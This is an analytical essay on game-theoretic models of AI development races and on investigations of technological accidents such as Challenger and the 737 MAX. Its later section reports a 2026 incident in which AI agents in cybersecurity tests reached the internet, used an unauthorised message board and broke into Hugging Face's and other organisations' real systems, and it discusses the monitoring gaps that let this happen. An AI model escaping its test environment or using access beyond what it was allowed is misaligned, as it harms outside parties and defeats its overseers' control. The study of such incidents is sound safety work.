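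Another objection is that nobody has the standing to choose society's values. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, argues that changing long-term values wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. In Baumann's account of the argument, spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one group promotes its values, others will promote opposing ones and their efforts will cancel out, so groups would do better to leave each other alone. Baumann answers that values are rarely exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare, and that good advocacy also gives people arguments they can use to make up their own minds. He considers advocacy uncooperative only where it simply promotes a conclusion. He adds that not cooperating can be rational, which is unlikely to reassure people with other values, although he thinks cooperation is plausibly the better strategy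 over time.

MacAskill tries to avoid choosing an ideal. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of disaster is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions through careful reflection. He also favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them, an idea he traces to Thomas Jefferson, who thought that no generation could bind the next and that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. This position is much easier to defend than a campaign for one ethical theory. But it isn't neutral, since a religious community that regards its doctrine as settled may see no benefit in open-ended reflection.

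Even if nobody sets out to shape an AI system's values, its developers, and the contractors they hire to rate answers during training, may build in their own assumptions without meaning to. A language model whose answers put loyalty and rule-following first could influence its users differently from one whose answers recommend complete honesty, and few of those users will have had any say in the choice.

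## Models of competition between AI developers

A developer that wants to be careful may still cut corners if it expects a less careful rival to win otherwise. Game theorists study this by specifying what each developer wants, knows and can do. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

### How enmity creates risk

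*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later researchers usually start from. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

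*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes a model in which every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. At e = 0.4, a rival's safe victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

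Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the runner-up trails the leader by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety below s − D, which gives it a payoff of almost s − D. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e. So the runner-up gains from undercutting when

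s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can't set its safety above D/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake, and setting it lower would add risk for no gain. It therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This matches the formula given by Armstrong and colleagues and restated by Bova and colleagues.

With a gap of D = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
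|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 |

The technology and the teams' skills are the same in every row. Only the relationship between the teams changes.

In the middle row, the leader would prefer complete safety, but then the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of nearly 0.8 instead of the 0.6 it would get from staying behind. The leader reduces its precautions to stay ahead, the runner-up reduces its own further, and they stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.5 and the runner-up's reaches 0.3. At that point the runner-up would get 0.3 from overtaking and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from staying behind, so it has no reason to cut again.

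This is an example of structural risk. If the leader alone went back to complete safety while the runner-up stayed at 0.3, the runner-up would win and the risk would rise from 50 to 70 percent. The leader's change would reduce the risk only if the runner-up noticed in time and restored some of its precautions.

In the formula, enmity is only the gap between winning and losing, so either money or friendship can change it. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose firms with an enmity of 0.4 pledge half the prize, and they regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster because they would have spent the money differently. The winner now gets 0.8 and a loser gets 0.6, which is three quarters as much. The effective enmity therefore falls to 0.25, and the risk in the example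 falls from 50 to 20 percent. The firms don't have to like each other any better, but they must believe that the winner will pay, and a firm powerful enough to win such a race might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

The zero in the bottom row depends on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, perfectly friendly teams could still cause a disaster. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win.

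### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. They solve the model for teams that know no team's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks when μ is 1.

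| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column. When everyone's capability is public, a larger field puts the top two closer together, with an average gap of a third for two teams and a sixth for five. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each of five teams expects to win only one time in five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with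 two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

The race is safest in every case when teams don't know where they stand. A team that sees a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must cut to stay ahead, but without that information it can't tell whether a small cut would win the race. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams might benefit from keeping their private knowledge secret in some situations, though they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

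When everyone's capability is publicly known, the average risk depends on μ and e only through the ratio μ/e, so halving enmity reduces risk exactly as much as doubling μ. With two teams, either change lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. Under that interpretation, engineers who halved the difficulty of making the AI safe would double μ, and so reduce risk as much as halving enmity would. This equality follows from how the model defines the score and the payoffs, and it doesn't show which change would be easier to achieve.

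### What makes cooperation easier

The race model has one number for the relationship between teams. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, separate the relationship into several parts. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider companies that can either cooperate, by investing an acceptable amount in responsible development, or defect by investing less. Five things make a company more willing to cooperate:

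- It is more confident that the others will cooperate too (high trust).
- It expects to gain more if everyone cooperates (shared upside).
- It expects to lose less if it cooperates and the others don't (low exposure).
- It expects to gain less by exploiting the others' cooperation (low advantage).
- It expects a worse result if everyone defects (shared downside).

Some invented payoffs show how these factors interact. Suppose each of two companies gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Cooperating is then the better choice only for a company that thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to cooperate. If insurance or a head start raised the exploited company's payoff from 0 to 2, that threshold would fall to 50 percent. But if exploiting a cooperative rival yielded 12 instead of 8, defecting would be better whatever the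 rival did, and trust could not help until the payoffs changed.

Law may help keep companies from racing to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also gain from being early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race this way is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive. They also compare two industries that regulate themselves. Observers generally consider the US nuclear operators' institute more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Law and context appear to work together here, so it is hard to separate their effects.

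Trust and incentives also reinforce each other. A company that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and suspicion spreads in the same way. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This was an attempt to start a cycle of mutual trust. How much such a promise reassures others depends on who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to building AGI.

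Askell and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. Being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Companies can neglect safety without deciding to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. But they think modeling competition as a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies interact repeatedly and can punish or forgive each other.

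### When rules help and when they harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which doesn't assume that companies calculate the best strategy. Its simulated developers copy whichever behaviour is earning more, with occasional mistakes and experiments. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always take precautions, never take them, or start by taking them and then copy its opponent's last move. Developers who skip precautions work faster but have some probability, p, of a setback that destroys all their gains.

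In a short race where the final prize matters far more than any income along the way, two safe developers share the prize at normal speed, while two unsafe ones share it v times as fast but lose it with probability p. Safe development is better for the pair when 1 > (1 − p)v, or p > 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour spreads only at a higher level of risk, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, and the full prize is worth 1 per unit of time at normal speed. A safe developer earns ½ against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer works v times as fast, so it earns v against a safe one and v/2 against another unsafe one, both multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the chance of a setback. Safe developers therefore earn more on average when ½ > (1 − p) × 3v/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

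If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers take precautions without any rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better by taking precautions but drift into skipping them, so a rule helps. Below 33 percent, they earn more by taking the risk, and a rule that forced them to take precautions would reduce welfare. Copying an opponent's last move doesn't change these thresholds, which suggests that reciprocity alone can't get developers to take precautions in a short race.

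In long races, where developers earn most of their income along the way, safe behaviour tends to win without intervention. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is low, developers can even be too cautious, and that encouraging risk-taking would raise welfare.

Their warning about harmful regulation depends heavily on whose welfare counts. They measure the average payoff of the developers in the race. The results still hold if the participants share the losses from a setback, but someone outside the race who could lose their job or life would want a rule at much lower levels of risk. A company might reasonably accept a 30 percent chance of ruining its product, but it would be unreasonable to accept the same chance of a disaster that spread to the public.

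Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied which developers compete with each other. Arranging the developers in a regular grid, so that each had the same number of rivals, barely changed the results. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer and fewer situations needed a rule. They suggest that regulators might influence the whole field by concentrating on a well-connected minority. That is encouraging if a handful of firms influence the rest of the AI industry, but it assumes that others copy these central firms, and the central firms might just as easily set a bad example.

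### Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race

Two models from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state might stop developing superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each state weighs the harm from a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely, against the advantage of coming first.

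For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where small leads matter, the model gives two thresholds. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other doesn't. In the wide range between, the outcome depends on trust, because each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

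When the gap in capability is moderate and the loss from a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because racing is its only chance of winning. Better relations might help by making second place less frightening, but trusting the leader to pause wouldn't be enough to make the trailing state pause.

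Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even a very severe catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from deploying AGI first. A player who deploys first pays an investment I. With probability π the AGI is safe and that player wins a prize V. Otherwise a catastrophe does damage D to each player (D here is not the gap between teams). The first player therefore expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The player who waits gets nothing if the AGI is safe and suffers the same damage if it isn't, so expects −(1 − π)D. The damage term is the same for both players and cancels, so deploying first is better whenever V > I/π.

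Suppose I is 1, π is 0.5 and the damage, D, is 10. A player prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12. When the prize is worth between 2 and 12, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If the damage were 100, the region would stretch from 2 to 102, because greater damage lowers the expected value of deployment without making players less likely to deploy.

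All this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan states this openly, treating the race as already under way and the opponent's acceleration as a default that nobody is trying to deter. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance the rival would also hold back, leaving both players with 0. With damage of 100, the expected loss from waiting falls from 50 to 45, and the prize must be worth more than 12 for deploying first to be better than waiting. That is six times the earlier threshold, because the damage no longer cancels out of the comparison. So the two papers mainly disagree about whether holding back can prevent a catastrophe or only change who causes it.

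Tan also considers the case where each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes its own AGI is 50 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 45 percent, then with damage of 10, a prize of 1 is enough to make it deploy, instead of 2. The more damage the player fears, the stronger its motive to deploy first. The people most worried about catastrophe could therefore race hardest if they also distrust their rivals' competence. Convincing them that the rival is competent, perhaps by letting engineers compare safety methods, would remove this motive without making either side less afraid of AI.

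The paper's remedies change the payoffs. A deployer could post a large deposit and lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. To match the deployer's interests to society's, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes is impossible for global ruin. A treaty could also share the prize. In the example with damage of 10, the loser would need about 45 percent of it, so any government that signed would give up most of the advantage of winning.

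Roussel and colleagues also make optimistic assumptions. They assume that pausing makes the eventual winner's AI completely safe, which is a lot to expect from a pause. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, they cite open letters, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. These show that concern has spread, but not whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times, or nine times, as bad as victory would be good. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

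### Restraint that rivals can check

In most of the models so far, each developer makes only one decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, and the firms' top speed is 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

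A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these numbers with the risk that racing creates, which they summarise as a constant rate of disaster:

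- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them at a safe pace forever.
- Between the two numbers, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range of risk runs from 0.5 to 1. One example has a risk of 0.9, near the top of that range. A firm with a small lead that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced immediately. The firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone, so whether they do depends on what each expects of the other.

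Technical progress can make those expectations matter less. If going beyond safety knowledge brings a constant level of risk, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms would then pace at much lower levels of danger, and the range in which they could get stuck in the wrong equilibrium would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1. Faster safety research thus partly substitutes for trust between firms, but only if it comes early enough. Even under the pacing strategy, a leading firm that is already far beyond safety knowledge keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

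Openness about capabilities looks helpful in this model, because developers can respond to what they see, but dangerous in the 2013 model, where they decide only once. In the 2013 model, a team that knew a rival's capability could judge how far to cut its precautions. In this one, a firm that sees a rival speed up can punish it by racing again, and that threat holds both back. If firms can hide new AI models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats gains a longer lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, where the risk is low enough that racing remains a credible punishment, pacing survives only if the delay is short.

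In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could sustain a pause when each might secretly break it. In the example, the trailing country is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and a secret programme could use them. Twenty-four months into the pause, the trailing country could catch up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

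Shorter warning times require more monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens at month 18.9. If both sides commit to matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, even without that commitment. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, which is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

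Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of either country's capabilities. Several inputs, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The cost of monitoring includes inspectors and equipment but leaves out what a government might lose by letting foreigners into its data centres. Including that would presumably shorten the agreement. The dates seem less reliable than the general finding that verification which is adequate at first can become inadequate if hardware keeps accumulating while research stands still.

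The table sets out what makes restraint stable in each model.

| Model | When restraint is stable | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | With public capabilities, the leader is fully safe if enmity is no larger than its lead | Complete safety is possible for a team that goes slowly |
| Tan | Not through fear of catastrophe; liability or a shared prize must change the payoffs | The rival will deploy anyway |
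| Roussel and colleagues | For evenly matched states, with trust if catastrophe costs 1.6 to 8.9 times the value of winning; without trust above that | A pause makes the eventual AI completely safe |
| Fudenberg and Koh | With the right expectations at middling risk; at high risk pacing is stable and constant racing isn't | Firms see each other's progress and can respond |
| Gan | While deterring a secret breakout costs less than either country gains | Each country can detect cheating in time to answer it |

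### Why the models can't measure trust

In several of these models, there is a range of conditions in which trust determines whether developers act safely or race. This refutes the claim that competition always forces self-interested developers to race. But both outcomes are possible within that range, and the models don't give a probability for either. Outside it, trust may make no difference. Estimating how much trust matters therefore requires knowing whether real conditions fall within that range.

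That requires numbers nobody has. Enmity measures how bad a developer considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, and no company or government has published a figure for it. Observers couldn't easily infer it from behaviour either, because different combinations of enmity and lead can produce the same safety level. A leader with a safety level of 0.5 might have an enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.2, or an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4. Observers also can't measure the safety level before a disaster, so even narrowing enmity down to such combinations is optimistic. Experiments in which people play race games for money can show whether players respond to changes in the payoffs, but the experimenter chooses those payoffs, so the results don't measure real developers' enmity.

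Efforts to build trust may also narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, which can cancel the safety benefit. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, but sharing also tends to help the weaker team catch up. If it halved both enmity, from 1 to 0.5, and the leader's gap, from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2 and the risk at 80 percent. Gan finds a similar problem between countries. A trailing country with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A merger avoids this problem because the former rivals no longer race each other, but few governments would consider it.

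The models also represent each company or state as a single decision-maker with stable goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party facing an election every four years may make choices that harm the country in the longer term. In the Uber case, former employees said that much of the pressure came from a demonstration for the company's own chief executive. Less enmity between companies would have done little to reduce that pressure.

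All five models in the table take the relationship between rivals as given or, at most, describe what would happen if it were better. None has an equation for how much a scientific exchange, an inspection or a year of calmer diplomacy would change it.

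## Investigations of technological accidents

In the race models, each company is a single decision-maker with one level of safety. Accident investigators ask who inside the company knew about a hazard, whom they told, and why the work went ahead anyway. Many draw on the discipline of system safety.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

An investigator looking for a single root cause works backwards from the harm to a part that broke or a person who made a mistake, and the remedy is then a better part or a more careful person. This is often right, but it can miss a lot when software and large organisations are involved. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines the field as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes her list of what this covers, which includes managers' attitudes,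 the licensing of critical staff, and the effect of the legal system on how freely people share information.

Dobbe argues that safety exists only at the level of a whole system, so nobody can establish it by examining an AI model alone. A reliable component meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong, or two components may conflict. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after a controller told one crew to descend while the plane's automatic collision-avoidance system told it to climb. That crew followed the controller, while the other crew followed its own automatic system's instruction to descend. Both automatic systems worked as designed, but the rules didn't make clear enough which instruction took priority.

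In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI by counting a developer's incentives, review procedures and habits as parts of an AI system, along with the model. A good score on a safety benchmark therefore describes only the model, and a company that treats the score as proof of safety ignores most of the system.

The drawback is that investigators can always find another contributing factor, and a manager who receives a list of 20 may not know which to fix first.

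Kroll and colleagues sort past disasters by six recurring failings: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, misplaced trust in safe components, and pushing responsibility onto operators. At Chernobyl, a planned safety test was delayed into the night because factories needed power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift didn't recognise the danger. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, so the department changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

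### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that people responsible for the boosters had known about the problem for years. Engineers saw an eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C), they found that gas had got past a seal. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew.

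On the evening before the launch, Thiokol advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

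Schedule pressure is part of the explanation, and so is a shift in the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study Kroll and colleagues draw on, also points to the "normalization of deviance", in which each flight that came back with a damaged O-ring and no disaster made the damage look more acceptable. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's own rules and believed the risk was tolerable. If she is right, more honest managers in the same posts might well have launched too, so the risk was largely structural.

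### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as Boeing had specified, but Boeing had designed it to rely on a single sensor.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to check the aircraft on its behalf knew of the test and didn't report it. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

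Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need simulator training. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per plane if they did need it. Drawing attention to the MCAS software would have put that promise at risk. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the software's good record in a military tanker as evidence for regulators, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots never learned about.

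After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Aviation law is much stricter than the rules for Uber's test cars in Arizona, but the FAA relied on Boeing's own staff to do much of the checking.

The engineers at Thiokol who knew about the hazard objected and lost the argument, so they needed authority. Protection for dissenters would have been more useful at Boeing, where much of the worrying information never reached the people who could have used it.

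### The AI agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) got out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The details of 27 June come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report.

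| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent reach the internet and use an unauthorised message board | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents | On-call staff decided that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An outage led the security team to open an incident | The team fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and testing resumed |
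| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the main intrusion into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, then to Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the tests; OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

As at NASA, the people who had the warning were not the ones who made the decision. The security team treated the July outage as a software problem, fixed the software and restarted the tests that had caused the outage. OpenAI now says some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

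OpenAI also had safeguards that it didn't use. It monitored the written reasoning of its models during most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also left out the protections on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The test itself encouraged persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

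*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs after these events became public, and found six in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment. Neither company noticed, and Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests live could have exposed the error sooner.

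A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described wider problems. The company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A large security drive that began in April had overlooked tests run by outside partners. Staff were producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models learn from, faster than they could vet them. During a freeze of about a month, they found faults in over 10 percent of the environments then in use. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws helped cause the incidents, but it hasn't established this.

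That is the clearest evidence of haste in either company's account. Neither account describes anyone skipping a check because of a deadline. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that new controls would come "at the cost of research velocity", which confirms that caution slows research but doesn't show that anyone had rejected those controls to save time.

The long delays came before the companies discovered the incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in late July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations within three days of identifying all three incidents, and told the public three days after that. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had already announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't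 noticed anything. A duty to report incidents quickly would therefore have achieved little here unless the companies also had to look for them.

The models themselves also contributed to the incidents. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its makers intend. By the end of August it blamed both, and it has since acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public product. Either better design or better management to contain the models could have prevented harm.

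Most of this evidence comes from the companies. The main outside account of the OpenAI incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, not how the company was managed. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI chose the investigators and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the warning in May and most of the period in which OpenAI failed to notice the breach. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contained little reflection on its decision-making or safety culture.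 According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, as the NTSB did after the Uber crash. Until someone interviews OpenAI's staff, it will remain unclear why those on call let the test continue on 27 June.

### The projects that ended well

Kroll and colleagues chose their disasters because earlier research had already found the relevant failing in each one. Their cases therefore show that rushed work and ignored warnings can contribute to disasters, but not how much they raise the risk. Estimating that also requires knowing how common these failings are in projects without accidents. Suppose an industry has 1,000 projects and 20 accidents, and 18 of the accidents happened on rushed projects. If 900 of the 1,000 projects were rushed, the accident rate is 2 percent for rushed and unrushed projects alike. If only 500 were rushed, the rate is 3.6 percent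 for rushed projects, nine times the 0.4 percent for the others.

Leaving out the successes can also hide a danger. Before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Some of these had been warm and some cold, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above and on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below.

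Hindsight causes a related problem, because a warning stands out more once a disaster has followed it. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs, about 23,500 for each breach. But it doesn't compare carefully configured tests with careless ones, so readers can't tell from it how much the breach rate would have fallen with better checking.

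### Whether good organisations can prevent such accidents

Researchers who study dangerous technologies disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody anticipated and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may even make these systems less safe by adding interactions.

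A group at the University of California, Berkeley, then studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and found fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. The group called such operations high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues, their staff typically treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, check each other's work, and investigate failures in order to improve the system rather than to punish someone.

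A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a plant has a serious accident once every 50 years on average, it still has a 67 percent chance of going 20 years without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked instead for near misses in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, and mostly agreed with Perrow. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm spread to an air base in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring set off the signal for war, and pilots headed for nuclear-armed interceptors.

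Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree less than they seem to, since accidents can be unavoidable in the long run and still become much rarer. Kroll and colleagues borrow from both. In practice, the two sides differ over what to do with a system that is complex and tightly coupled, which seems a fair description of hundreds of agents sharing the same infrastructure. Perrow would redesign the system to separate its parts, or give it up, while a high-reliability researcher would rely more on training the people who run it.

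### Safety climate and accident rates

Surveys of ordinary workplaces avoid part of the selection problem because they include places where nothing went wrong. Researchers measure safety climate, which is workers' shared impression of how seriously their managers take safety, and compare it with accident records. Christian, Bradley and colleagues pooled such studies in *Workplace Safety* (2009) and found a correlation with accidents and injuries of about −0.39 for the climate of whole work groups and −0.14 for individual workers' perceptions, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation. Climate accounts for roughly 15 percent of the variation in accidents between groups and 2 percent between individuals.

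Some of the correlation between safety climate and injuries probably arises because injuries worsen the climate. Workers who see a colleague hurt may think less of their managers. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries.

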